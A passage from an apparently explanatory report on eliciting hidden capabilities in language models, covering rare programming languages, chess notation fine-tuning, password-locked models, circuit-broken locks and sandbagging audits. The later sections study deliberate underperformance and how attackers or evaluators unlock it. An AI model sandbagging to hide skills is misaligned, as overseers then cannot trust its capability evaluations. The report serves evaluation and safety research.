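Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the inventors of these rare languages made them awkward on purpose. Scarcity alone doesn't seem to explain the models' results. Sharma and Chopra count 125 public code repositories for Whitespace and 86 for Befunge-98, which lays out its instructions on a grid. Yet the models solved some problems in Befunge-98 and none in Whitespace.

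The kind of failure also depended on the language. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they could run, usually because they broke the rules of the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, its programs more often ran but gave the wrong output. GPT-5.4 knew enough of these two languages to write valid code, but not enough to express its method in their few instructions.

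A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, used the same problems in four of the languages. This time the models worked as agents, able to edit files and run programs as often as they liked, with up to three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4's results changed almost completely:

| Language | Public repositories | GPT-5.4, best of five prompting methods | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
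| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often avoided writing in the rare format directly by writing Python programs that generated the code. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test.

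When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79. It had solved only 5 in the earlier study, which gave it five rounds of feedback. The studies differ in several ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that being able to test programs freely recovered part of the loss and working in a familiar language recovered most of the rest.

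Weaker agents did not find this solution by themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the Brainfuck problems, and still solved 12 when given written advice to use a generator. With a small library of helper code, which contained no solutions to the problems, it solved 64. This is an elicitation gap of 65 percentage points, although the researchers had to build the library from the work of stronger agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 4 to 7 with the same library, so its low score was much closer to its real limit.

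### Changing only the notation

The languages in these experiments differ in what they require of a programmer as well as in format. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to changing format alone. It reports tests of base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into chat assistants. The models acted as agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from Python projects. Only the notation for recording thoughts, commands and results changed between conditions.

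One option was JSON, a strict notation of brackets, labels and quotation marks that programs use to exchange data. Markdown is a looser notation for headings and lists, and XML puts a tag at the start and end of each part. The fourth option used Markdown for the model's thoughts and XML tags for its commands. These are the success rates in a single attempt:

| Notation | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
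| --- | --- | --- |
| JSON | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown with XML | 33.00% | 42.00% |

Each model made three attempts at each task. Qwen succeeded in 13 of 300 attempts in JSON and 99 of 300 in the mixed notation. Even with three tries at a task, Qwen had only a 13% chance of solving it at least once in JSON, compared with a 33% chance in a single try with the mixed notation.

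This is strong evidence that format can hide a skill, but weaker evidence about the effect of rarity, because JSON is common on the internet. Qin and colleagues suggest that base models struggle to fit a whole interaction into such a rigid structure, and that the mixed notation resembles the command logs in their training data. Long reasoning written inside JSON may still be rare, and a misplaced quotation mark there can make the whole message invalid.

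The same researchers found that a model can master a format and still lack the skill to solve the tasks. They tested a model of their own at several points during its training. In the second stage, its share of valid commands rose from about 80% to 97%, but it solved only about 10% of the tasks. It solved 27% in the third stage, when they added records of agents at work to the training data and trained the model on longer texts.

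The effect is probably smaller in chat models, and most people never use a base model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared chat and base models on a set of test questions and found that almost all chat models were less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than their base models. The figures for Qwen and MiMo are more relevant to someone testing an open-weight base model, because a poor choice of notation could reduce the model's score to an eighth of its best value.

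### Whether the effect shrinks as models improve

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which trivial changes to spacing, separators and capital letters moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than the weaker GPT-3.5, though still affected by it. The study of chat and base models likewise found that larger models within a series were less sensitive. A single worked example in the prompt also reduced sensitivity substantially.

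Some of the remaining effect has little to do with skill. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports on 140,000 answers that four chat models gave in five different formats. Sensitivity to format varied sharply between models, and much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the grading program could find an answer in the response. An attacker reading the same response could often find it, so an evaluator should check rejected answers before counting them as failures.

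The most recent broad test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four, and those in a group differ only in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, which requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a group, they averaged 85.8%.

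Changes in presentation don't account for all of that drop. A model that got each answer right 97.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had that single-try accuracy, scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Individual groups give clearer evidence that small changes matter. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of the question. That version accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined.

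Newer models did better on the strict measure. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered wrongly, so the test exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Poor perception is a separate weakness, like poor counting in the analogy puzzles, and it can hide a model's other skills when a task presents its information in a picture. More reasoning did little to fix it. Reducing the reasoning effort of one Gemini 4 model lowered its strict score by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

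The model still shows, to a small degree, the habit that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-4. In about 8% of its wrong answers, it answered the familiar version of a question and overlooked a changed detail, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers in the test.

Easy questions may make current models look more robust to format requirements than they are. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites research by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick in which most closed-weight models performed as well, or nearly as well, when they had to give structured answers. Open-weight models lost more, but recovered most of the loss when they could reason first and format the answer afterwards. *Capacity, Not Format* tested Claude Opus 4.7, a closed-weight model, on problems near the limit of its ability, taken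 from the difficult mathematics competition AIME. It scored 5.3 percentage points lower with structured output than with ordinary prose instructions that carried the same information.

This matches o1's results, in which the gap between common and rare tasks reappeared once the tasks became harder. Dangerous capability evaluations often work in this range, because the decision is hardest when a model can do some of the hazardous tasks but not others. A five-point loss matters less there than GPT-5.4's much larger losses in rare programming languages, but those losses almost disappeared once the model could run its own code.

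## The chess experiment: fine-tuning the same skill in two formats

Most of the experiments so far changed a task's format without changing the model's parameters. In June 2024, Theodore Chapman fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to play chess in two formats and compared the results. One version ended up clearly better than the other, which suggests that light fine-tuning doesn't fully restore the performance a model loses in an unfamiliar format.

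Chapman's post, *Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, challenges a common way of estimating the most a model can do. An evaluator fine-tunes the model on high-quality examples using a sensible prompt, then concludes that nobody could get much more from it for much less money. This assumes that fine-tuning with a different prompt would have given a similar score. That is a natural assumption if the skill is latent, because fine-tuning with any reasonable prompt should then soon reach the same ceiling.

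### The set-up

Standard algebraic notation (SAN) names a piece and the square it moves to, so "Nf3" means knight to f3. In the block format, the user's message gave the game so far as a numbered list in SAN, and the model replied with the next move. In the move-by-move format, the user and the model took turns, sending each move as a separate chat message. Chapman points out that reading this version takes little more than skipping a couple of lines after each move. One variant also put the moves into words.

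The instructions also varied. Some block prompts asked the model to play at a rating of 2000, the level of a strong club player. Others told it which colour it was playing, listed examples of correctly written moves, or repeated the task at the end.

The test positions came from about 6,000 games between people, 500 between versions of the chess engine Stockfish, and 300 played by GPT-3.5 models. Chapman stopped each game at a random point and asked the model for the next move. Chapman then measured how often the model's move was illegal, and how much worse it left the position, in Stockfish's evaluation, than Stockfish's own move would have. The second measure is called regret.

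Illegal moves are a more informative measure than regret here. Regret can be calculated only for legal moves, and Chapman compared prompts only on positions where all of them had produced a legal move. This excluded the positions where mistakes were most likely, so regret probably understates the effect of format.

### The results

Before fine-tuning, the best chat prompt produced illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%, excluding prompts that often produced something other than a chess move. Removing the line about the 2000 rating made little difference. Repeating the task at the end helped a lot, and adding example moves hurt. One of the three examples, "aRxd3#", was miswritten (the R should come first), which may have contributed.

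The move-by-move prompts did worse than the block prompts on both measures, but at this stage the difference looked like more of the same variation.

Chapman then fine-tuned the model separately on each prompt, holding the training data constant. The method was best-of-N fine-tuning, in which a model proposes N answers and trains on the best. The differences among the block prompts largely disappeared. The move-by-move prompts formed a separate group, on which the model still made more illegal moves. Its regret also appeared higher on them, but that difference was less clear.

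Chapman also checked how often the models chose the same move. The five models fine-tuned on block prompts agreed with one another most often. The models fine-tuned on move-by-move prompts agreed with those five less often than models given block prompts did before any fine-tuning, so move-by-move training had apparently failed to bring out the same way of playing.

None of the fine-tuned chat models avoided illegal moves as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Chapman gave this model a game record with a header for a world championship match. Without fine-tuning, it made illegal moves about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White.

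Small differences in error rate matter over a whole game. If errors were independent, a model with a 0.25% error rate would have a 90% chance of making 40 legal moves in a row. At a 5% error rate, the chance would be 13%, and at 25% it would be about one in 100,000.

The chat model might not have been able to match the completion model's record, because the two were trained differently after their initial training on text. Chapman leaves open whether the chat format or the chat training caused the chat model's weaker play. The comparison between block and move-by-move prompts is cleaner, since both conditions started from the same chat model.

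### Objections to the inference

Chapman concluded that a model's performance after fine-tuning in one format is not a useful upper bound on what many people could achieve by each trying a different format. The better format is easy to guess in chess, but Chapman was more concerned about tasks where the best way to present the information is not obvious, such as METR's tests of whether a model can replicate itself and adapt.

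Fabien Roger, who had worked on password-locked models (models trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password), replied that the title was too strong. GPT-3.5 had probably been trained on a huge amount of chess in exactly this notation. That might make it unusually bad at chess in any other format, so the result might not generalize well to other models or tasks.

Roger also suspected that Chapman had not fine-tuned the model enough. He expected a strange format to need many more examples, though not a huge number. He asked how many examples Chapman had used, whether Chapman had searched for a good learning rate, and whether each result came from a single run. The post gives none of these details. OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adjusts only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and Roger thought this might be too weak. He wondered whether training on known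 good moves would close the gap, since best-of-N can't teach a good move that the model never proposes.

A second commenter argued that small changes in a fine-tuning set-up can greatly affect performance whatever the format, so Chapman's results might mostly reflect how hard it is to fine-tune well. The commenter still thought it plausible that a serious effort at fine-tuning brings out more capability than a serious effort at prompting, which is closer to what people mean when they treat fine-tuning as an upper bound.

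The post now has the narrower title that Roger suggested, *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024).

Random problems with fine-tuning don't explain the results very well, because the results split by format and random problems should have affected both formats. Too little training is a better explanation. If that is what happened, fine-tuning can still elicit the skill in the unfamiliar format, but it takes more training.

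The amount of extra training matters, because enough training can teach chess to a model that has never seen it. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter model from scratch on 13.4 million chess positions and their best moves. The model then found a correct move in 84.6% of positions from a set of checkmate puzzles. If GPT-3.5 had needed training on that scale to succeed, its success would not have shown that the skill was latent.

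Whichever explanation is right, a few lines of scaffolding that collected the moves into one list would have helped more than Chapman's fine-tuning.

### Getting the model to rewrite the game

Some users had already found that sending the whole game worked. Nicholas Carlini gave a model a game record headed with the names of Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen and asked it to continue the text. The prompt in *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* supplied the full list of moves at every turn, and ChatGPT then played roughly as well as a decent club player who can't see the board.

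In November 2024 a blogger called Dynomight improved the prompt for a newer chat model, GPT-4o, and got it to play almost as well as the older completion model, according to Willison (2024) in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. The two changes that helped most were including three examples, each showing a game so far and a legal next move, and having GPT-4o repeat all the previous moves before giving its own.

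By repeating the moves, the model puts the game back into one block just before it has to answer, which a scaffold would otherwise do. The success of Dynomight's examples doesn't necessarily contradict Chapman's result, because Chapman's examples were isolated moves with no games attached, while Dynomight's also showed how a move follows from a game.

Some evidence supports Roger's suspicion that OpenAI's models were a special case. Willison quotes an OpenAI paper saying that GPT-4's training data included games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual file format for moves in SAN, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, reports Dynomight's observation that other developers' base and chat models differed much less at chess. A format effect this large may therefore have depended on an unusual set of game records in the training data.

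### Reinforcement learning in different notations

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models to solve chess puzzles by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They used 19,200 training positions, and a separate chess network scored each move. One training run took about 14 hours on four A100 graphics processors. The models levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles, compared with 66.5% for chess models rated about 1800.

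Their main prompt described the board in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which records where every piece stands, and listed the legal moves in SAN. They report no measurable improvement from other notations. Replacing the board with the move history, or including both, made little difference.

This is weak evidence that format doesn't matter, because the models had little skill for a bad format to hide. Before training, none of them could correctly write out the board after one to five moves. Without a list of legal moves in the prompt, they learned nothing useful from reinforcement learning.

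The notation for moves did matter. Hwang and colleagues also tried Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation, which chess programs use to communicate. It gives only the squares a piece moves from and to. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) gives an example in which "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" becomes "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3". Models trained with UCI did substantially worse than models trained with SAN. This looks like Chapman's result again, with different models and a different training method.

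Hwang and colleagues suggest UCI is rarer than SAN in the models' original training data. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) offers the same explanation for why its models made fewer illegal moves in SAN. But *ChessQA* (2025) calls UCI ubiquitous online and says models have almost certainly seen it.

The two notations also carry different information, which may explain part of the gap. SAN names the piece and marks captures, checks and checkmates, but UCI does not. One prompt that Hwang and colleagues print includes "Qg7#" in its list of legal moves, where the # means checkmate. A model could solve that puzzle by picking the move with the #, without understanding the position. To isolate the effect of rarity, an experimenter would have to remove these hints from SAN or add them to UCI.

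Even a very common format can be the worse choice. Junkin and Nathanson (*Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, 2025) trained one model on lists of moves and another on board positions, for about three weeks each. Both almost always played legal moves, but the model trained on move lists found Stockfish's preferred move 40% of the time, compared with just over 60% for the model trained on board positions. Junkin and Nathanson argue that a model given only moves must first work out where the pieces are. The two models learned from different datasets, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

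### Trying more than one format

Chapman's figures describe one model that is now several generations old. Later models differ in how sensitive they are to format, and it would have been hard to predict which ones would be sensitive. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that Grok 3 Mini played about equally well with three ways of showing the board. OpenAI's o4-mini did 15% better with a board drawn in plain text characters than with one drawn in chess symbols, and a further 6.7% better with FEN. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model had similar starting scores with three board formats.

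The practical lesson is to try different formats, including during fine-tuning. An evaluator who had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on move-by-move prompts could have seen its score improve and level off, and mistaken that score for the model's limit. Trying several wordings of the same format would not have uncovered the better format. Agreement between fine-tuned models also doesn't prove that they have reached their limit, since Chapman's five block-format models agreed closely and still made more illegal moves than the completion model.

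Some of this search takes little effort. *Game Arena* (2026), a set of contests between language models, gives each model both the board in FEN and the full list of moves, so nobody has to guess which format it reads better. A model that makes an illegal move gets three more tries.

Feedback from a scaffold can sometimes replace fine-tuning. Tang tested RedPajama 3B, a small general-purpose model, with a program that checked each move and gave the reason for any rejection. With up to ten tries, the model produced a legal move in 95.3% of positions with this feedback and 50.8% without it. ChessGPT, a version of the same model fine-tuned on a large collection of chess text, produced a legal move in 98.3% of positions with the same program.

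The program also raised RedPajama's share of correct moves from 2.0% to 21.2%, but this gain is harder to interpret because the program used Stockfish to reject weak moves as well as illegal ones. Some of the chess skill therefore came from the engine.

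## Experiments on how little training brings out an existing skill

When Chapman's fine-tuned chess models still played illegal moves, nobody could tell how much skill the training had failed to bring out, because nobody knew how well the chat model could play at its best. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a skill themselves. They measure a model's ability, train it to do badly in ordinary use, and then test how much additional training it takes to restore the original score. Skills hidden this way usually take very little training to recover.

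### Locking a skill behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. For each training problem, they collected a good answer from a strong model and a poor answer from a much weaker one. They then fine-tuned a model to give the good answer when the password appeared before and after the problem, and the poor answer otherwise. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the poor-answer examples contained a wrong password, to teach the model to respond only to the right one.

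The poor answers had to be real attempts. A small model such as Pythia-1B often doesn't meaningfully try to solve a problem, so Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned the small model to imitate the strong model as well as it could. The locked model's answers therefore resembled those of a weak model doing its best.

In this set-up, the locked model's score without the password is the starting point, and its score with the password is the target a perfect elicitation method should reach. An evaluator testing an ordinary model has a starting score but no known target.

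The experiments cover only skills that a prompt could bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the capability itself, gets the model to show it. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating French words could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. The experiments therefore don't measure what an attacker could add with tools or a large training run.

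### Unlocking with demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock the models by fine-tuning them on correct answers, without using the password. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for programming and mathematics, and the researchers used reference answers for the other two tasks.

| Task | Locked model | Demonstrations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing programs | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Often one for most of the hidden performance |
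| Mathematics problems | Deepseek-7B-Math | Often one for most of the hidden performance |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Also very few, but the score levelled off well below the target |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | A few hundred |

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations because each answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. A choice between four letters carries at most 2 bits, while a complete program gives the model hundreds of places to learn what a good answer looks like.

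The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below the target, however many examples they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

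Correct demonstrations can also be hard for a model to imitate. On the task of explaining mistakes, training on the reference explanations left a large performance gap. Training on explanations written by the strong model, which Greenblatt and colleagues had trained from the same base model, closed the gap almost completely. An evaluator who has only human experts' answers to a hazardous task might face the same problem, because the model may approach the task differently.

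Unlocking one skill often unlocked others. After training on 512 demonstrations from a single branch of mathematics, a locked model did as well on the other branches as it did after training on a mixture of branches. When a model had both programming and mathematics locked, training on either one also improved the other. This was true even when each had its own password, although the separate locks were less effective to begin with. On the multiple-choice questions, the benefit varied by subject.

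An attacker could then use harmless examples to release a hazardous skill. But the researchers had used one training run to lock all these skills, so the model may have learned a single rule ("answer badly unless there is a password") that any good demonstration would undo. Difficulties with a rare format may not share a single cause like this.

The locks were also somewhat fragile. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning the locked model on a few of the weak model's poor answers raised its score slightly, which good elicitation can't explain. Greenblatt and colleagues judged this effect too small to account for their main results. It was strongest when they trained for four times as many passes through the data.

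### Unlocking with rewards

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell whether an answer is correct.

In the simplest version, called expert iteration, the locked model wrote 640 answers each round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64. After 50 rounds, it had written 32,000 answers and trained on 3,200 of them. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing programs and explaining mistakes. A second method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, used about 26,000 answers and also worked on those tasks.

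Both methods depended on how good the model's initial answers were. A model imitating Pythia-1B almost never solved math problems, so it had few successes to learn from and did much worse on that task. Reinforcement learning failed completely on a model that the researchers had locked into producing random words.

Reinforcement learning often reached high scores in fewer steps when Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned the locked models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, a weak model, though better than Pythia-1B.

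This result is relevant to formats in which a model rarely produces a valid answer, such as the programming language Whitespace, where most of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they could run. Reinforcement learning would get little signal from such attempts. Training the model first on a few valid but unremarkable programs might produce enough successes for reinforcement learning to begin, and these programs would be much easier to write than expert solutions.

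### Locks that resist prompting

Ordinary locking trains a model's outputs without constraining how the model produces them. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more robust kind of locked model using circuit-breaking, which trains the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and writing a reply). *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a two-step version, in which the researchers lock a model with a password in the usual way, then train its internal representations to differ when the password is missing.

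Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning, and steering (changing the model's internal activity while it runs) as ways to recover the hidden skill. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the true ability of both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning brought out the circuit-broken model's skill. They also found signs that combining techniques works better than using any one alone, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever the evaluator has the necessary access.

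An evaluator who had tried these methods only on multiple-choice questions would have concluded that prompting was enough. One possible reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter, while a program has to be correct from start to finish. A prompt that partly undoes the lock could therefore be enough for multiple-choice questions but not for programming, which hazardous work usually resembles more closely.

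The failure of steering would have surprised some researchers. When Roger and Greenblatt published a post about their password-locked models, one reader gave an 80% chance that an unsupervised steering method would get past the password with about 100 trial vectors. Steering methods differ, so Hofstätter and colleagues' result doesn't settle that prediction.

Another low-effort method is to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, this partly recovers the suppressed skill without demonstrations or training. This method could also help with an unfamiliar answer format, since the opening words show the model what kind of text to produce.

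### Changing only a few parameters

Another way to measure how little training a skill needs is to limit how many of the model's parameters the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much of the score improvement from full fine-tuning can be recovered this way. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical language model, recovered up to 50% of the improvement. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The pattern held across model families and sizes, in several subjects and task formats, and in reasoning models.

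A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters and the share recovered. The curve flattens near the top, so recovering the last few percentage points takes many more parameters. For example, if the curve runs along the logarithm of the parameter count and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 (invented values within the reported ranges), reaching 99% would take about 130,000.

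The target here is less certain than in the password experiments, because full fine-tuning may teach a model something new as well as bring out skill it already had. Part of the difference may therefore not be latent skill.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves the original model frozen and adds a small adjustment to many of its weight matrices:

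W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

W is one of the model's original matrices, and U, Σ and V describe its most important directions. The P matrices are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many of the model's matrices can share them. With 13 such numbers, the entire change to the model takes up 26 bytes.

These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent, after training on difficult mathematics problems. The average covers six tests, including the three shown.

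| Trained parameters | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and 196 gave 87%.

A change this small can't contain much mathematics. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold at most 208 bits, about the size of a 26-letter phrase in plain text. In practice they probably hold less. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning stores about 4 bits per parameter, which would give 13 parameters about 50 bits and 100 parameters about 400. The model's other 7.6 billion parameters must already have contained most of what it needed to solve these problems.

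Some of the improvement may come from format instead of reasoning. In a separate experiment, Morris and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K alone and reported that training 13 parameters raised its score on that test from 76% to 91%. The higher baseline of 88.2% comes from earlier work by other researchers. If the two baselines differ because of the prompt or how the grading program found the answer, most of the 15-point gain could reflect the model learning how to present its answers.

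The models' familiarity with the material may also explain part of the result. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models at every size tested, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. A skill is easiest to bring out when the model has already been trained heavily on it in the same format.

### Few parameters, many attempts

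Finding even a tiny change to a model can take a lot of training. Each run in the table went through 8,523 problems three times, with eight answers per problem each time, for a total of about 205,000 graded answers. The total was the same no matter how many parameters the researchers trained.

Whether demonstrations or rewards work better seems to depend on whether trainable parameters or training examples are scarce. With 13 trainable parameters, supervised fine-tuning on written solutions raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 83%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on written solutions uses up capacity on irrelevant details, such as the author's wording. A reward conveys only whether the answer was right. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, which had no such limit on parameters, a single demonstration often did what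 otherwise took thousands of graded answers.

An attacker with an open-weight model has little reason to train only 13 parameters when even small standard adapters have millions. Good demonstrations are likely to be scarcer than trainable parameters, and the password experiments are the better guide to that limit.

The number of demonstrations needed also depends on the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The same method improved the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions only slightly or made them worse.

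The smaller models got better at predicting the text of new solutions but not at solving problems. They may have picked up the style of the demonstrations without having the skill to use it. An evaluator who watched only the training loss would have missed that their problem-solving hadn't improved. Morris and colleagues improved the 7-billion version with rewards, so it evidently had some reasoning skill to bring out, and its failure to benefit from 29 demonstrations would have been poor evidence of its limits.

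### Comparing latent and taught skills

The results so far concern skills that researchers knew or suspected were latent. To show that latent skills need little training, researchers also have to compare them with skills the model really lacks. *Bits That Count* makes this comparison using excess description length, which measures how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples.

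One paper found that bringing out a latent skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of the model's maximum performance. The experiments covered several model families and sizes, and tasks ranging from arithmetic and reading comprehension to science questions and multi-step reasoning.

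The study includes controlled experiments on prior knowledge, because the tasks a model learns quickly might just be simpler than the others. It reports that the difference in learning speed depends causally on whether the model already has knowledge relevant to the task.

A score that rises slowly during fine-tuning is still hard to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but need a lot of training to use it in the test's format. Controlling for subject knowledge doesn't settle this, because a model that struggles only with the format has the knowledge.

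### Whether a rare format works like a lock

A password-locked model and a model facing a rare format can get the same low score for different reasons. The locked model could use the skill fluently before training hid it, and it still produces good answers whenever the password appears. Unlocking it means removing the need for the password, whereas a model facing a rare format may need training to connect its skill to that format for the first time.

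Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their models had been trained to give good answers to exactly these tasks, so good answers may have been more salient to the models than in a naturally occurring case. They expect fine-tuning to need more examples when good answers are less salient, and they consider their results less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. In their post, Roger and Greenblatt call password-locked models "not an amazing model" of accidental failures.

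The results may be optimistic even for sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports success with training-based elicitation on models made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

One of Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments comes closer to the case of a rare format, because the format of the problem took the place of a password. The researchers trained the model to give strong answers to mathematics problems in English with formulas in LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics. They also trained it to give weak answers to problems in Spanish with formulas in ASCII-Math, a plain-text notation. During this training, the model never saw a strong answer in the second format.

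A few correct solutions in Spanish and ASCII-Math were enough to unlock the skill in that format, as few as an ordinary password-locked model needed. The reverse arrangement, with the skill available only in Spanish, gave similar results. Reinforcement learning also worked about as well as it did on the password-locked model.

This is the best evidence here that a skill can transfer between formats with little training, but it is an easy case. Spanish is a common language, and the model had plenty of practice reading and writing the weak format during the locking process, even if many of the answers were wrong, so the fine-tuning didn't have to teach it what a solution in Spanish looks like.

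A toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues suggests that a skill is easier to unlock if the model once used it openly. They trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned all the functions openly and were locked afterwards. Others learned from the start to apply half of the functions only when given a password. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same level, though the number of demonstrations was still small.

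A factor of two to four would matter little if it applied to rare formats, since one demonstration would become at most four. But the second group had still practised the full skill in the same notation, just without the password. The chess results suggest that the increase can be larger when the notation or layout changes, although Chapman may have trained the models too little.

The missing experiment would keep a model's skill constant and vary only its experience with a format. The toy functions would be a convenient place to start. Researchers could train several models on all 32 functions in the usual digits and invent a second notation that replaces the digits with unfamiliar symbols. One model would never see the new notation, while the others would see different amounts of it, but only in unrelated exercises such as copying strings of symbols.

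The researchers would then fine-tune each model on worked examples in the new notation that used only 16 of the functions, and test it on the other 16. Since these examples would contain no information about the other functions, success on them would mean that the model had connected the notation to a skill it already had. Two further models would make the scores easier to interpret:

- A model that never learned the 16 test functions should fail on them. If it succeeded, the test would be leaking the answers.
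- A model that practised every function in both notations from the beginning would show how well a fluent model can do, in case the new notation is simply harder.

If four examples were enough even for the model that had never seen the notation, the password results would probably extend to rare formats. If the model needed thousands, or learned only the functions in its examples, a rare format could be nearly as big an obstacle as a missing skill. Researchers would then need to repeat the experiment on a large pretrained model, with programming or mathematics in an invented notation, because 18-million-parameter models may connect formats less readily than current models do.

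## Agent tests run again with better scaffolds and small budgets

The password experiments recovered hidden skills by changing a model's parameters. An attacker can also improve the scaffold, the program around the model, without changing the parameters. Several groups have measured how much this helps by rerunning the same agent tasks on a model with a different scaffold. Many of these tasks involve hacking, so they are closer to a dangerous capability evaluation than chess or arithmetic is.

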